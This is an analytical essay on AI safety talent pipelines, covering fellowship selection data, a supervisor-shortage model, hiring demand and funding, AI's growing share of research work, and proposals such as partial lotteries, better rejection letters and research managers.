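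In 2024, MATS divided researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, "connectors" come up with new lines of research, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Most employers wanted iterators above all, though organisations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Few wanted connectors, and one interviewee said that plenty of people already had ideas that weren't very good. By late 2025 technical organisations still preferred iterators, but most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experiments. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked, so it is risky to design a two-year training plan around these forecasts.

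*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging for newcomers. The 80,000 Hours survey, by Barnes and Benjamin Todd, covered 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations. Several said that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, could get jobs outside technical research after a short course or a fellowship. Barnes was writing for job hunters and doesn't say how many said this. The survey doesn't necessarily conflict with the MATS interviews, which were mostly about the technical research jobs that these respondents excluded.

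### Who can apply for the advertised jobs

On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations were advertising 69 jobs through public feeds. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) classed 6% of them, or about four jobs, as open to early-career applicants. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 adverts gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four years.

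With a sample this small, one organisation advertising four internships would almost double the early-career share. The share also depends on how jobs are classified. A job that requires three years' experience doesn't count as early-career, although Barnes's respondents would consider some people with three years' experience or less. "Chief of staff" counts as a senior title, although Kairos and Constellation think ambitious junior people could learn that job.

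The snapshot also covers only public adverts. AIS Hiring Snapshot says it probably understates how hard the field is to enter, because organisations fill many senior jobs through their networks without advertising them. But employers also hire fellows they have watched at work for months, and those jobs may never be advertised either.

A rough comparison suggests that job adverts miss a lot of junior hiring. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, or about 1,200 a year. If 6% were open to early-career applicants, there would be about 70 a year for the 2,000 or more people who should finish fellowships in 2026. Yet MATS says that 80% of its older alumni work in the field. Many graduates must be finding work through contacts, grants or jobs that don't look junior. So the number of junior adverts is a poor guide to how many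 newcomers the field employs, though it is good evidence that people without contacts have few ways in.

### How a shortage of supervisors builds up

A simple model shows why training can either relieve the shortage or make it worse. Suppose the field has 100 supervisors, each of whom can supervise three newcomers at a time, and newcomers need three years before they can work independently. The field then has 300 supervised places, so 100 people can start each year. If programmes produce 200 graduates a year, half of them won't find a place, however good they are.

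The number of places grows only if newcomers become supervisors faster than existing supervisors leave. Suppose a fifth of newcomers become supervisors after their three years, and a tenth of supervisors leave each year. The table shows the result in a typical year under these and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Newcomers who can start | New supervisors | Supervisors who leave | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
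| As above | 100 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Newcomers need six years of supervision | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only 5% of newcomers become supervisors | 100 | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Supervisors take four newcomers each, but only 10% become supervisors | 133 | 13 | 10 | +3 |

In the last row, the supervisors help more people now but less well, so the field grows more slowly later. In every case, someone who starts today takes up a place for years before they can offer one to anyone else.

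Fellowships also use supervisors' time. Suppose a three-month fellowship takes up a place for a quarter of a year, but its graduates then need only two and a half years of supervision in a job instead of three. Without any fellowship, the field could employ 100 newcomers a year. With one, the result depends on its size:

| Fellows a year | Places the fellowship uses | Fellows who get jobs | Fellows who don't |
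|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 27 | 109 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 100 | 80 | 320 |

A fellowship for 109 people increases the number of newcomers employed in the field by nine. With 200 fellows it adds none, and with 400 the field employs fewer newcomers than it would without a fellowship, because supervisors spend so much time on people who will never get a job.

The larger fellowship could still be worthwhile. Employers could choose the best 80 of 400 people after seeing them work, and those 80 might achieve more than 109 people chosen with less information. The fellows also do research during the fellowship. But these benefits have to outweigh both the lost places and the time that 320 people spend preparing for jobs that don't exist.

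The numbers are invented, and three newcomers per supervisor may be too high. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows in each cohort, although most of those mentors have other jobs. A fellowship may save more than the six months of later supervision assumed here, but MATS wrote in 2024 that picking applicants who were "90 percent of the way there" was more reliable than training even a fast learner from scratch.

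The model also leaves out supervisors outside the field. People who have learned research from a professor during a doctorate, or learned to work in a large codebase from colleagues at an ordinary company, need less time from the field's own supervisors. An organisation can also free its senior researchers to supervise more people by hiring someone to manage projects and staff. In the 2024 interviews, organisations with around 20 employees particularly wanted people who could do this.

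### Managers, operations staff and policy experts

80,000 Hours tags each job on its board with up to three skills. Here are the most common ones among the 3,654 postings, alongside the figures for 349 leadership posts.

| Skill | All postings | Leadership posts |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
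| Management | 14% | 52% |

Research is the most common skill overall, but employers rarely list it as a main requirement for leaders. The operations figures are probably a little too high, because the board counted strategy jobs as operations until mid-2024. A leader may need to understand research even if the job isn't tagged as research.

Job adverts measure demand, but not how hard the posts are to fill. An employer might fill a research post within a week and spend a year looking for a head of operations, but each would count as one posting. Barnes and Todd asked more directly which people were hardest to find, and the answers were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Another hundred graduates of technical research fellowships would do little to fill these gaps.

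Employers in governance told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works, including which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Candidates can easily learn some of this from a book, but employers thought people needed to work in government to learn when to raise an issue, how to build relationships with people who disagree, and when to accept part of what they wanted. So a policy fellowship that produces only papers may leave its graduates without the experience employers want most.

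Few programmes train people for this work. The Astra fellowship had only two field-building fellows in the first half of 2026, and the residency run by Kairos and Constellation has since replaced that track. A reader of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* wanted more paid programmes for people who aren't researchers, but had no clear idea what those programmes should look like.

Recruiting these people may be quicker than training them. In the 2024 interviews, MATS found that good managers were plentiful in the wider job market, and that organisations often successfully hired managers with little previous contact with AI safety. Researchers from outside the field could need six months or more to catch up. An experienced manager also needs less supervision than a new graduate and can take some work off senior researchers, so hiring one can increase the number of places in the model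 straight away.

### More money than grantmakers can spend

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's writer, shared the 2025 figure with the writer privately.

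The field may get much more money. The guide cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be roughly $2 billion to $5 billion a year. By comparison, 80,000 Hours thinks philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026.

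Bergal's capacity-building team had 11 members, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmaking staff, so roughly 33 people had $1 billion to distribute, or about $30 million each. Several funders told 80,000 Hours they were worried about finding enough grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens more. Its guide describes no well-developed training route for the job. Funders also set a high bar because they have to trust a new grantmaker with millions of dollars.

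Money alone doesn't produce supervisors. If donors spend it mainly on fellowship places, more people could end up waiting for supervision or jobs. Donors could instead pay experienced people to leave other jobs, support new organisations, or fund researchers who can already work independently. But 80,000 Hours points out that AI safety organisations have to compete for experienced people with an AI industry whose funding and staff are growing even faster.

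### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

In May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving asked more people to apply for grantmaking jobs. He wrote that the foundation routinely hired fewer people per round than it had planned, and that it had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year. If the foundation failed to hire someone, those grants would usually be delayed by another year.

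One reader said that organisations say they desperately need people, then reject thousands of very smart people who put a lot of effort into applying. Having heard such appeals before, the reader had stopped urging suitable friends to apply. The reader also wanted adverts to state that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, perhaps with six or more years' experience, as a member of Muehlhauser's team had once explained.

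Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with that explanation. He had hired four people around the end of their studies, and all had directed large sums within 18 months. But the foundation could take on only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers to supervise them. Another reader observed that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. So even at this foundation, a good junior candidate may be turned down because nobody has time to manage them, while a job for an experienced person stays unfilled.

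Employers can also have plenty of applicants but hardly anyone with the right combination of skills. Suppose 600 people apply for a senior policy job, of whom a fifth know enough about AI safety, a tenth have worked in government and a tenth have managed people. If these traits are unrelated, only about one applicant has all three. If three organisations want that person, at least two posts stay empty and almost 600 people get a rejection.

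An employer willing to teach a new recruit about AI safety could choose from about six applicants instead of one. A short course on AI safety for people with government and management experience would have much the same effect. A research fellowship for the other applicants would not widen the employer's choice, because they would still lack the experience the job needs.

Some jobs probably stay unfilled because organisations are bad at hiring. A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained that staff often take on recruitment without expertise in it. The reader said they have no written description of good performance, so they fear making a mistake and favour people they already know. Such organisations would keep turning away good candidates even if programmes trained many more of them.

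The reader of Muehlhauser's post also asked why the foundation couldn't give more to groups it already supported, and named five that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some might spend the money well but not as well as other groups, some wanted a wider range of donors, and some were waiting for a grantmaker to have time to look at them again. His new staff would probably spend most of their time working out which projects were missing and finding people to found them. This takes far longer than answering applications, and it calls for judgement that a new graduate is less likely to have.

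### When AI does the junior work

AI systems now do much of the routine research that organisations might once have given to junior staff. Anthropic began publishing figures on this in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

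A task counts as AI-led if Claude can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude, the model being assessed, then studied how people did them and rated how far AI had taken over. The 26% figure covers AI development in general, and only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety. That probably understates safety's share of the work, because safety research usually needs less computing power.

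The evaluator METR spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment supports the claim that AI is doing valuable research work, but it doesn't show what has happened to junior jobs.

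Many employers expect to require more of newcomers because of AI. According to interviews by MATS Research, senior engineers told AI agents what was wrong with badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it and built things that someone later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who could choose good research questions and direct AI systems. The interviews predate the rise in Claude's share of AI-led work at Anthropic from about 1% to 26%, so the change may come sooner than employers expected.

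AI may also let newcomers contribute earlier. One commenter on Bergal's post thought people don't need five years of research experience to be useful, especially now that models can fill gaps in their knowledge. The commenter added that training programmes attract very able people, who will already be using AI to improve their skills.

Data on AI-assisted programming support both views. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write code. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, which suggests that a beginner can now accomplish a lot. But people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude for each instruction.

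Skill at choosing what to do may not protect newcomers from automation for long either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of Claude at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The effect of AI on the supply of supervisors depends on how senior people use it. In the model above, if each supervisor replaces one of three newcomers with AI agents, 67 newcomers can start each year and the field gains about three supervisors a year instead of ten. The field may get more research done now but have fewer people able to supervise later. If AI instead halves the time newcomers need before they can work independently, 200 can start each year and the field gains 30 supervisors a year. An organisation that needs results this year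 has good reason to use agents in place of newcomers, even if the field would benefit from training more people.

Bergal's readers also disagreed about whether early-stage training still makes sense if very capable AI is only a few years away. The reader who guessed that half of new entrants would always lag behind AI at research expected AI systems better than the top human experts to arrive in 2028. This reader agreed that newcomers don't need five years of experience, but thought that people who know too little about AI safety would soon be managing groups of AI agents that another agent could manage just as well.

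Someone else objected that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that most comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk. They added that some could come from tools that help governments or companies coordinate. The first reader replied that people who can't contribute to research still have a harder time, because potential mentors and collaborators gain little from working with them. That is a serious problem for a would-be researcher, but a smaller one for someone who has spent ten years in government and can teach a mentor something.

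The delay before newcomers can supervise others matters much more if timelines are short. A student who starts an introductory course in January 2027, takes a year to get a job and needs three years of supervision could supervise others from 2031. If AI overtakes the best experts in 2028, the student's value to the field depends almost entirely on what they can do in their first year or two. In that case, a programme would do better to teach experienced managers and policy staff about AI, which might take weeks, than to recruit secondary-school students. If AI takes until 2036, the student could supervise others for five years, and training students now could be one of the main ways to relieve the shortage.

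## Ways of selecting that lose fewer capable people

A programme with no spare mentors can still change how it chooses people and what it tells those it rejects. Critics of the current filters and defenders of selectivity could both accept many of the suggested changes, but most are untested in AI safety. No programme seems to have published a trial of different rejection letters, tracked the applicants it referred to another programme, or allocated places by lottery.

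### Open early stages and a low floor

Cheap assessments are usually inaccurate, so selectors should use them to reject only a few people and make the harder decisions after seeing some work. An open course followed by a selective fellowship allows this. The course gives someone with a thin CV a few weeks to produce work that selectors can judge, for a small fraction of what a fellowship place costs.

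The course also takes up applicants' time, and a fellowship may still turn them down at the end. People who can already show good work should be able to skip the course. Nobody seems to have compared fellows chosen on their coursework with fellows chosen from application forms.

A score can do the same job within one application round if reviewers use it as a floor, rejecting everyone below a low mark and ignoring differences above it. The MATS selection analysis recommends a floor at about the 30th to 40th percentile of people who reach the third stage. *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* argues that this wouldn't exclude anyone with a real chance, but the results contradict that.

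| Position by score in the third stage | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 58 | 11 |
| Second-lowest tenth | 59 | 4 |
| Third-lowest tenth | 56 | 17 |
| Fourth-lowest tenth | 62 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 340 | 97 |

A floor at the 40th percentile would have spared mentors 235 of the 575 applications, but it would also have removed 33 of the 130 people they wanted. A floor is still sensible, but this one is too high. A programme could check its floor by sending mentors a random one in twenty of the applicants below it, without saying which ones they are. If mentors want almost none of these applicants, the floor is safe.

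### Dropping tests and paying for trials

If 1,000 people take a two-hour test, together they spend about one working year on it. Dropping a test that doesn't help would save that time, and might bring in people with jobs or children who can't spare the 22 hours that yeedrag spent on one application. The MATS coding test is the obvious test to drop, because fellows' scores didn't predict their mentors' ratings. But mentors only rated applicants who had been selected, which could have hidden a real relationship.

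A programme could find out whether its test predicts later work by giving the test for one round and hiding the scores from everyone who chooses the fellows. The scores of those admitted would then vary more, so a real relationship with later work would be easier to see. One cohort of 120 fellows would still leave the correlation uncertain by about 0.18 either way, so the programme would probably need several cohorts.

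Work trials give selectors far more information than a test. Some employers who spoke to MATS Research thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials purely for assessment, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. A month may be enough to show whether someone works well in a team, but not whether they can choose their own research questions.

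Paying one person for a four-week trial at the rate of the MATS summer 2026 stipend costs $5,000. An employer who tries five people for one post would therefore spend $25,000, plus a good deal of time on supervision, but would be less likely to reject someone more capable than their CV suggests. Even a paid trial excludes people who can't leave their job for a month, so employers would need a part-time version. In ordinary jobs, work samples predict performance moderately well, but they usually last hours rather than weeks. AI safety employers don't seem to have published anything on how well their trials predict later work.

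### What a well-connected referee adds

In summer 2026, only 250 of the 2,203 MATS applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation, and mentors ranked these applicants almost three times as often as the others. *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* recommends showing selectors more prominently whether an applicant has such a referee.

Employers have good reason to trust these referees. One employer complained to MATS Research that "every professor says their students are brilliant", but a researcher who has supervised 20 fellows can say how the latest compares with the others. That comparison helps an employer who has no time to correct a bad hire.

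Knowing such a researcher also depends partly on living in the right city or having already got into a programme. Of the 189 people whom mentors ranked, 140 had no referee at a safety organisation, so requiring one would have excluded most of the people mentors wanted. Even a small bonus for having one may be unfair. In the MATS data, reviewers' marks already reflected any information the referee provided about later ratings, so the bonus would reward well-connected applicants twice for the same thing.

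Selectors could keep most of the information in references by asking every referee the same specific questions and reading the answers before they see where the referee works. Some employers want each fellow to finish their programme with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. These evaluations would make references easier to compare, but would help only people who had already got into a programme. Part-time projects and paid trials could give others a chance to earn an evaluation.

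### Drawing lots between similar candidates

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak applications, sometimes accept outstanding ones outright, and choose among the rest at random. Several research funders now use this method, partly because reviewers agree so little about proposals in the middle.

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, measured agreement among reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.31 and 0.50 when panels scored a middle group of applications for postdoctoral fellowships. It was at least 0.82 when other panels scored all the proposals for project grants, including very good and very bad ones. Reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but struggle to rank good proposals of similar quality.

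The Swiss method puts a proposal in the lottery only if its place in the ranking is uncertain enough to matter:

1. A statistical model adjusts the scores for reviewers who are unusually strict or generous.
2. It estimates each proposal's rank, with a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true one.
3. The funder draws a provisional line at the last proposal it can afford.
4. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the others.

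With this method, three of the five fellowship panels would have needed no lottery. In each of the other two, lots would have picked two winners from four candidates. The funder chose a 50% range to keep these groups small, and a wider range would put more proposals in the lottery. According to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, lots affected only 9 of 278 proposals when the foundation first used them for project grants in March 2021.

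The size of the lottery matters a lot. The table uses the earlier example of 2,203 applicants for 126 places, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and ability.

| Method | Average ability of those admitted (standard deviations above the pool) | Number of the best 126 admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 126 highest scores | 1.00 | 33 |
| Take the top 86, then draw 40 from the next 80 | 0.99 | 32 |
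| Draw all 126 from the top 60% | 0.32 | 11 |
| Draw all 126 from everyone | 0 | 7 |

A small lottery near the cut-off barely lowers the ability of the people selected, but it mostly changes which capable people the programme rejects rather than how many. A large lottery is much worse than the noisy ranking it replaces.

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves this more generally. If a funder trusts its statistical model of how scores relate to quality, some fixed rule does at least as well on average as any lottery, so noisy scores alone are not a reason to use a lottery.

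A lottery can do better than picking the highest score when nobody knows how the scoring errors arise. If reviewers can't tell which of two candidates is better, and an unnoticed bias affects the scores, a programme that always picks the higher score could be wrong every time. A coin toss would pick the better candidate half the time, whatever the bias. Goldberg and colleagues' method extends this idea to many candidates, maximising the number of top candidates a funder can expect to select in the worst case. A lottery also saves reviewers from long arguments over tiny differences, and it creates the comparison group that programmes need to measure their effect.

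Evidence on the quality of lottery winners comes mainly from the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder that supported unusual research ideas. In each round from 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals from those it thought worth funding. The foundation then put all the fundable proposals, including the jury's picks, in a drum and drew the same number at random. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in both groups led to publications, and that patent applications didn't differ either.

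The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. The foundation funded only 183 projects in total, including those from before the lottery, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Publishing something is also a low standard for a scheme meant to find breakthroughs. If one project in 50 produced most of the value, the jury could have been much better than the lottery at picking those projects without affecting these figures.

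Lotteries may attract applicants who expect reviewers to treat them unfairly. Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science in the UK, has drawn lots among all applications that meet a quality threshold, and about 60% do. Applications rose by about 70%, from around 600 a round to over 1,100, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two others that kept ordinary review and found about 500 extra applicants a year.

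The share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 11% to 17%, mostly because their share of applications rose from 13% to 19%. If the number of grants stayed the same, the surge in applications cut each applicant's chance by almost half, so a popular fellowship might not welcome a similar surge.

Once people have applied, a lottery does little to reduce bias. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses a lottery to choose among proposals just below its top band. NERC's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) found a small reduction in bias that could have been due to chance. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals would barely have narrowed the gaps between groups, because reviewers had already decided which proposals were fundable.

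The edges of a lottery group can be as arbitrary as an ordinary cut-off. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah found in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) that, under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change someone's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose letting the chance rise steadily with the score. In their example, four candidates compete for two places, with chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. A steeper rise makes the method more like ordinary ranking, and a flatter one makes it more like a lottery for everyone.

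In AI safety, drawing lots would suit bootcamps and part-time courses better than MATS, where mentors choose their own fellows. MATS could still draw lots to decide which of several similar applicants to interview. Programmes would have to tell applicants beforehand that lots might be used. The Swiss funder tells applicants by letter when lots decided the outcome, so those who lose at least learn that their proposal was very good. Rejected applicants also seem to accept a lottery more readily, according to the British Academy's chief executive in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

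### Passing on applicants and explaining rejections

In summer 2026, MATS mentors wanted about 63 people they couldn't take, and another programme might have had room for them. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek suggests inviting such people straight to another programme's interview stage, or keeping a shared database of strong applicants who agree to be listed.

In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow drafts a letter that a rejected applicant could show to other fellowships. It explains how the programme reached its decision, recommends fast-tracking the person's application, and attaches their answers. The fellow acknowledges that the letter takes much longer to write than a standard email and would write one only for strong candidates. At half an hour each, letters for 63 people would take about 32 hours.

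Sharing only positive recommendations would avoid the serious risk that programmes copy each other's mistaken rejections. When five programmes judge applicants separately, someone wrongly rejected by one has four more chances. If the others saw the first programme's low score, they might reject that person too. Even a list of recommended people puts others at a disadvantage, so programmes that use one should reserve some interviews for people who aren't on it.

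Even programmes that share nothing else can tell rejected applicants that capacity was the reason. SPAR tells applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, and that a rejection is not a judgement of their potential. This is honest, but a standard message can't tell each applicant how close they came. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* recommends writing at least two versions of the rejection letter, each with next steps suited to the applicant's level. This takes little work if the programme has already sorted its applicants.

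Rejection letters should also say when people can apply again, since returning applicants to MATS did better than first-time ones in summer 2026. About 49% of returning applicants reached the third stage for experimental research, compared with 31% of first-timers. Among those who reached it, mentors ranked 26% of returning applicants and 15% of first-timers. The last stage therefore mattered at least as much as the earlier ones, although *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of the difference to the early stages. Recording each person's earlier result would help MATS find out why returning applicants do better.

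### Candid advice

People who give advice can avoid false certainty by working out how much a result tells them. With the same assumptions as before, these are the chances that someone is among the best 5.7% of applicants:

| What the adviser knows | Chance |
|---|---|
| The person applied | 5.7% |
| The programme made an offer | 26% |
| The score was just below the cut-off | 18% |
| The programme rejected them, with no further detail | 4.5% |
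| The score was average | 3.4% |
| The score was one standard deviation below average | 0.8% |

A rejection alone hardly changes the odds, so an adviser who knows nothing else has no basis for telling someone to give up. A low score is much more informative. A programme could honestly tell an applicant with a low score that they are unlikely to get a place next year, without making any claim about what they could do after five years of practice or in a different job.

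Applicants can judge advice more easily when they see the evidence behind it. They learn more from "We spent ten minutes on your form and found the research plan vague" than from "you aren't ready", and they can see what the reader couldn't have known. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, the organisers of a workshop for experienced professionals said they had turned away some top candidates for lack of room and had surely misread a handful of others.

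Blunt advice can be useful if it is clear who should follow it. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommends that people stop applying for places, but only if they expect powerful AI soon, keep getting rejected, can motivate themselves and have enough savings. A student with no savings can therefore tell that the advice isn't meant for them.

Applicants who know the odds can also decide for themselves whether to apply. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a post from the fellowship programme Pivotal, offers a calculator. If an application takes ten hours and someone values their time at £50 an hour, a 3.5% chance justifies applying if they value a place at more than about £14,300. For someone who hates applying and values those hours at £200 each, the figure is about £57,000. The average rate is a poor guide for people far above or below the usual standard, and the calculation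 leaves out the time reviewers spend on each extra application.

### Paid routes for experienced people and generalists

None of this helps people who never apply, or who can't take a fellowship designed for recent graduates. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* sets out a plan for recruiting mid-career people, modelled on an event called Praxis. The Praxis organisers used competition results to find the best debaters of the past decade and invited them directly. The debaters did some reading, spent two days in talks and discussions, and then got help with applications. The plan would add introductions to possible co-founders and grants to cover the move into AI safety.

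Recruiting people for their record in another field reaches those who would otherwise never consider AI safety, and a long career is better evidence of ability than an application form. It can also be narrow, since competition results leave out people whose work isn't ranked. One reader worried that brilliant debaters might persuade the field to follow the wrong strategy. Another doubted that a week of reading and a weekend workshop would be enough training for most jobs, though it might be for operations. The post has no figures on how many of the debaters changed career.

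How much people need to learn depends on the job. Żurek reports that organisations can usually hire for finance and legal work from outside the field, but that programme managers need to understand AI safety. She believes almost no groups of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. A reader disagreed, citing the environmental, labour and civil rights movements. The reader noted that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has chapters in every state and about four million members. Another reader, commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, complained that many job adverts ask for start-up experience when people learn the same skills elsewhere.

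A paid placement of three to six months would let an organiser from one of these movements learn about AI safety on the job. It would require at least a salary and some supervision, but an experienced organiser could soon take work off other people. Żurek's own six months on the Astra fellowship gave her a mentor and contacts, and she can't imagine becoming a field-builder from outside the field without something similar.

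### More research managers

Better selection can't help people whom a programme rejects because its mentors have no time for more fellows. Research managers can free some of that time by keeping projects on track and helping fellows with problems that don't need a senior scientist. Żurek points out that research managers needn't be great researchers, so some people whom research fellowships reject could do this job well.

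MATS asked its mentors about research management after its winter 2023–24 programme. The median mentor reported getting 10% more done because of it and valued it at $3,000. If one manager supports ten mentors, that comes to $30,000, or about three months' pay at $120,000 a year. This would roughly cover the manager's pay, before counting any benefit to the fellows.

If 100 mentors with 120 fellows put the whole 10% of extra time into supervision, they could take about 12 more fellows. This estimate relies on mentors' own guesses, and many mentors would probably spend the extra time on research. A programme could test it by giving managers to a random half of its mentors and counting how many fellows each mentor is willing to take next time.
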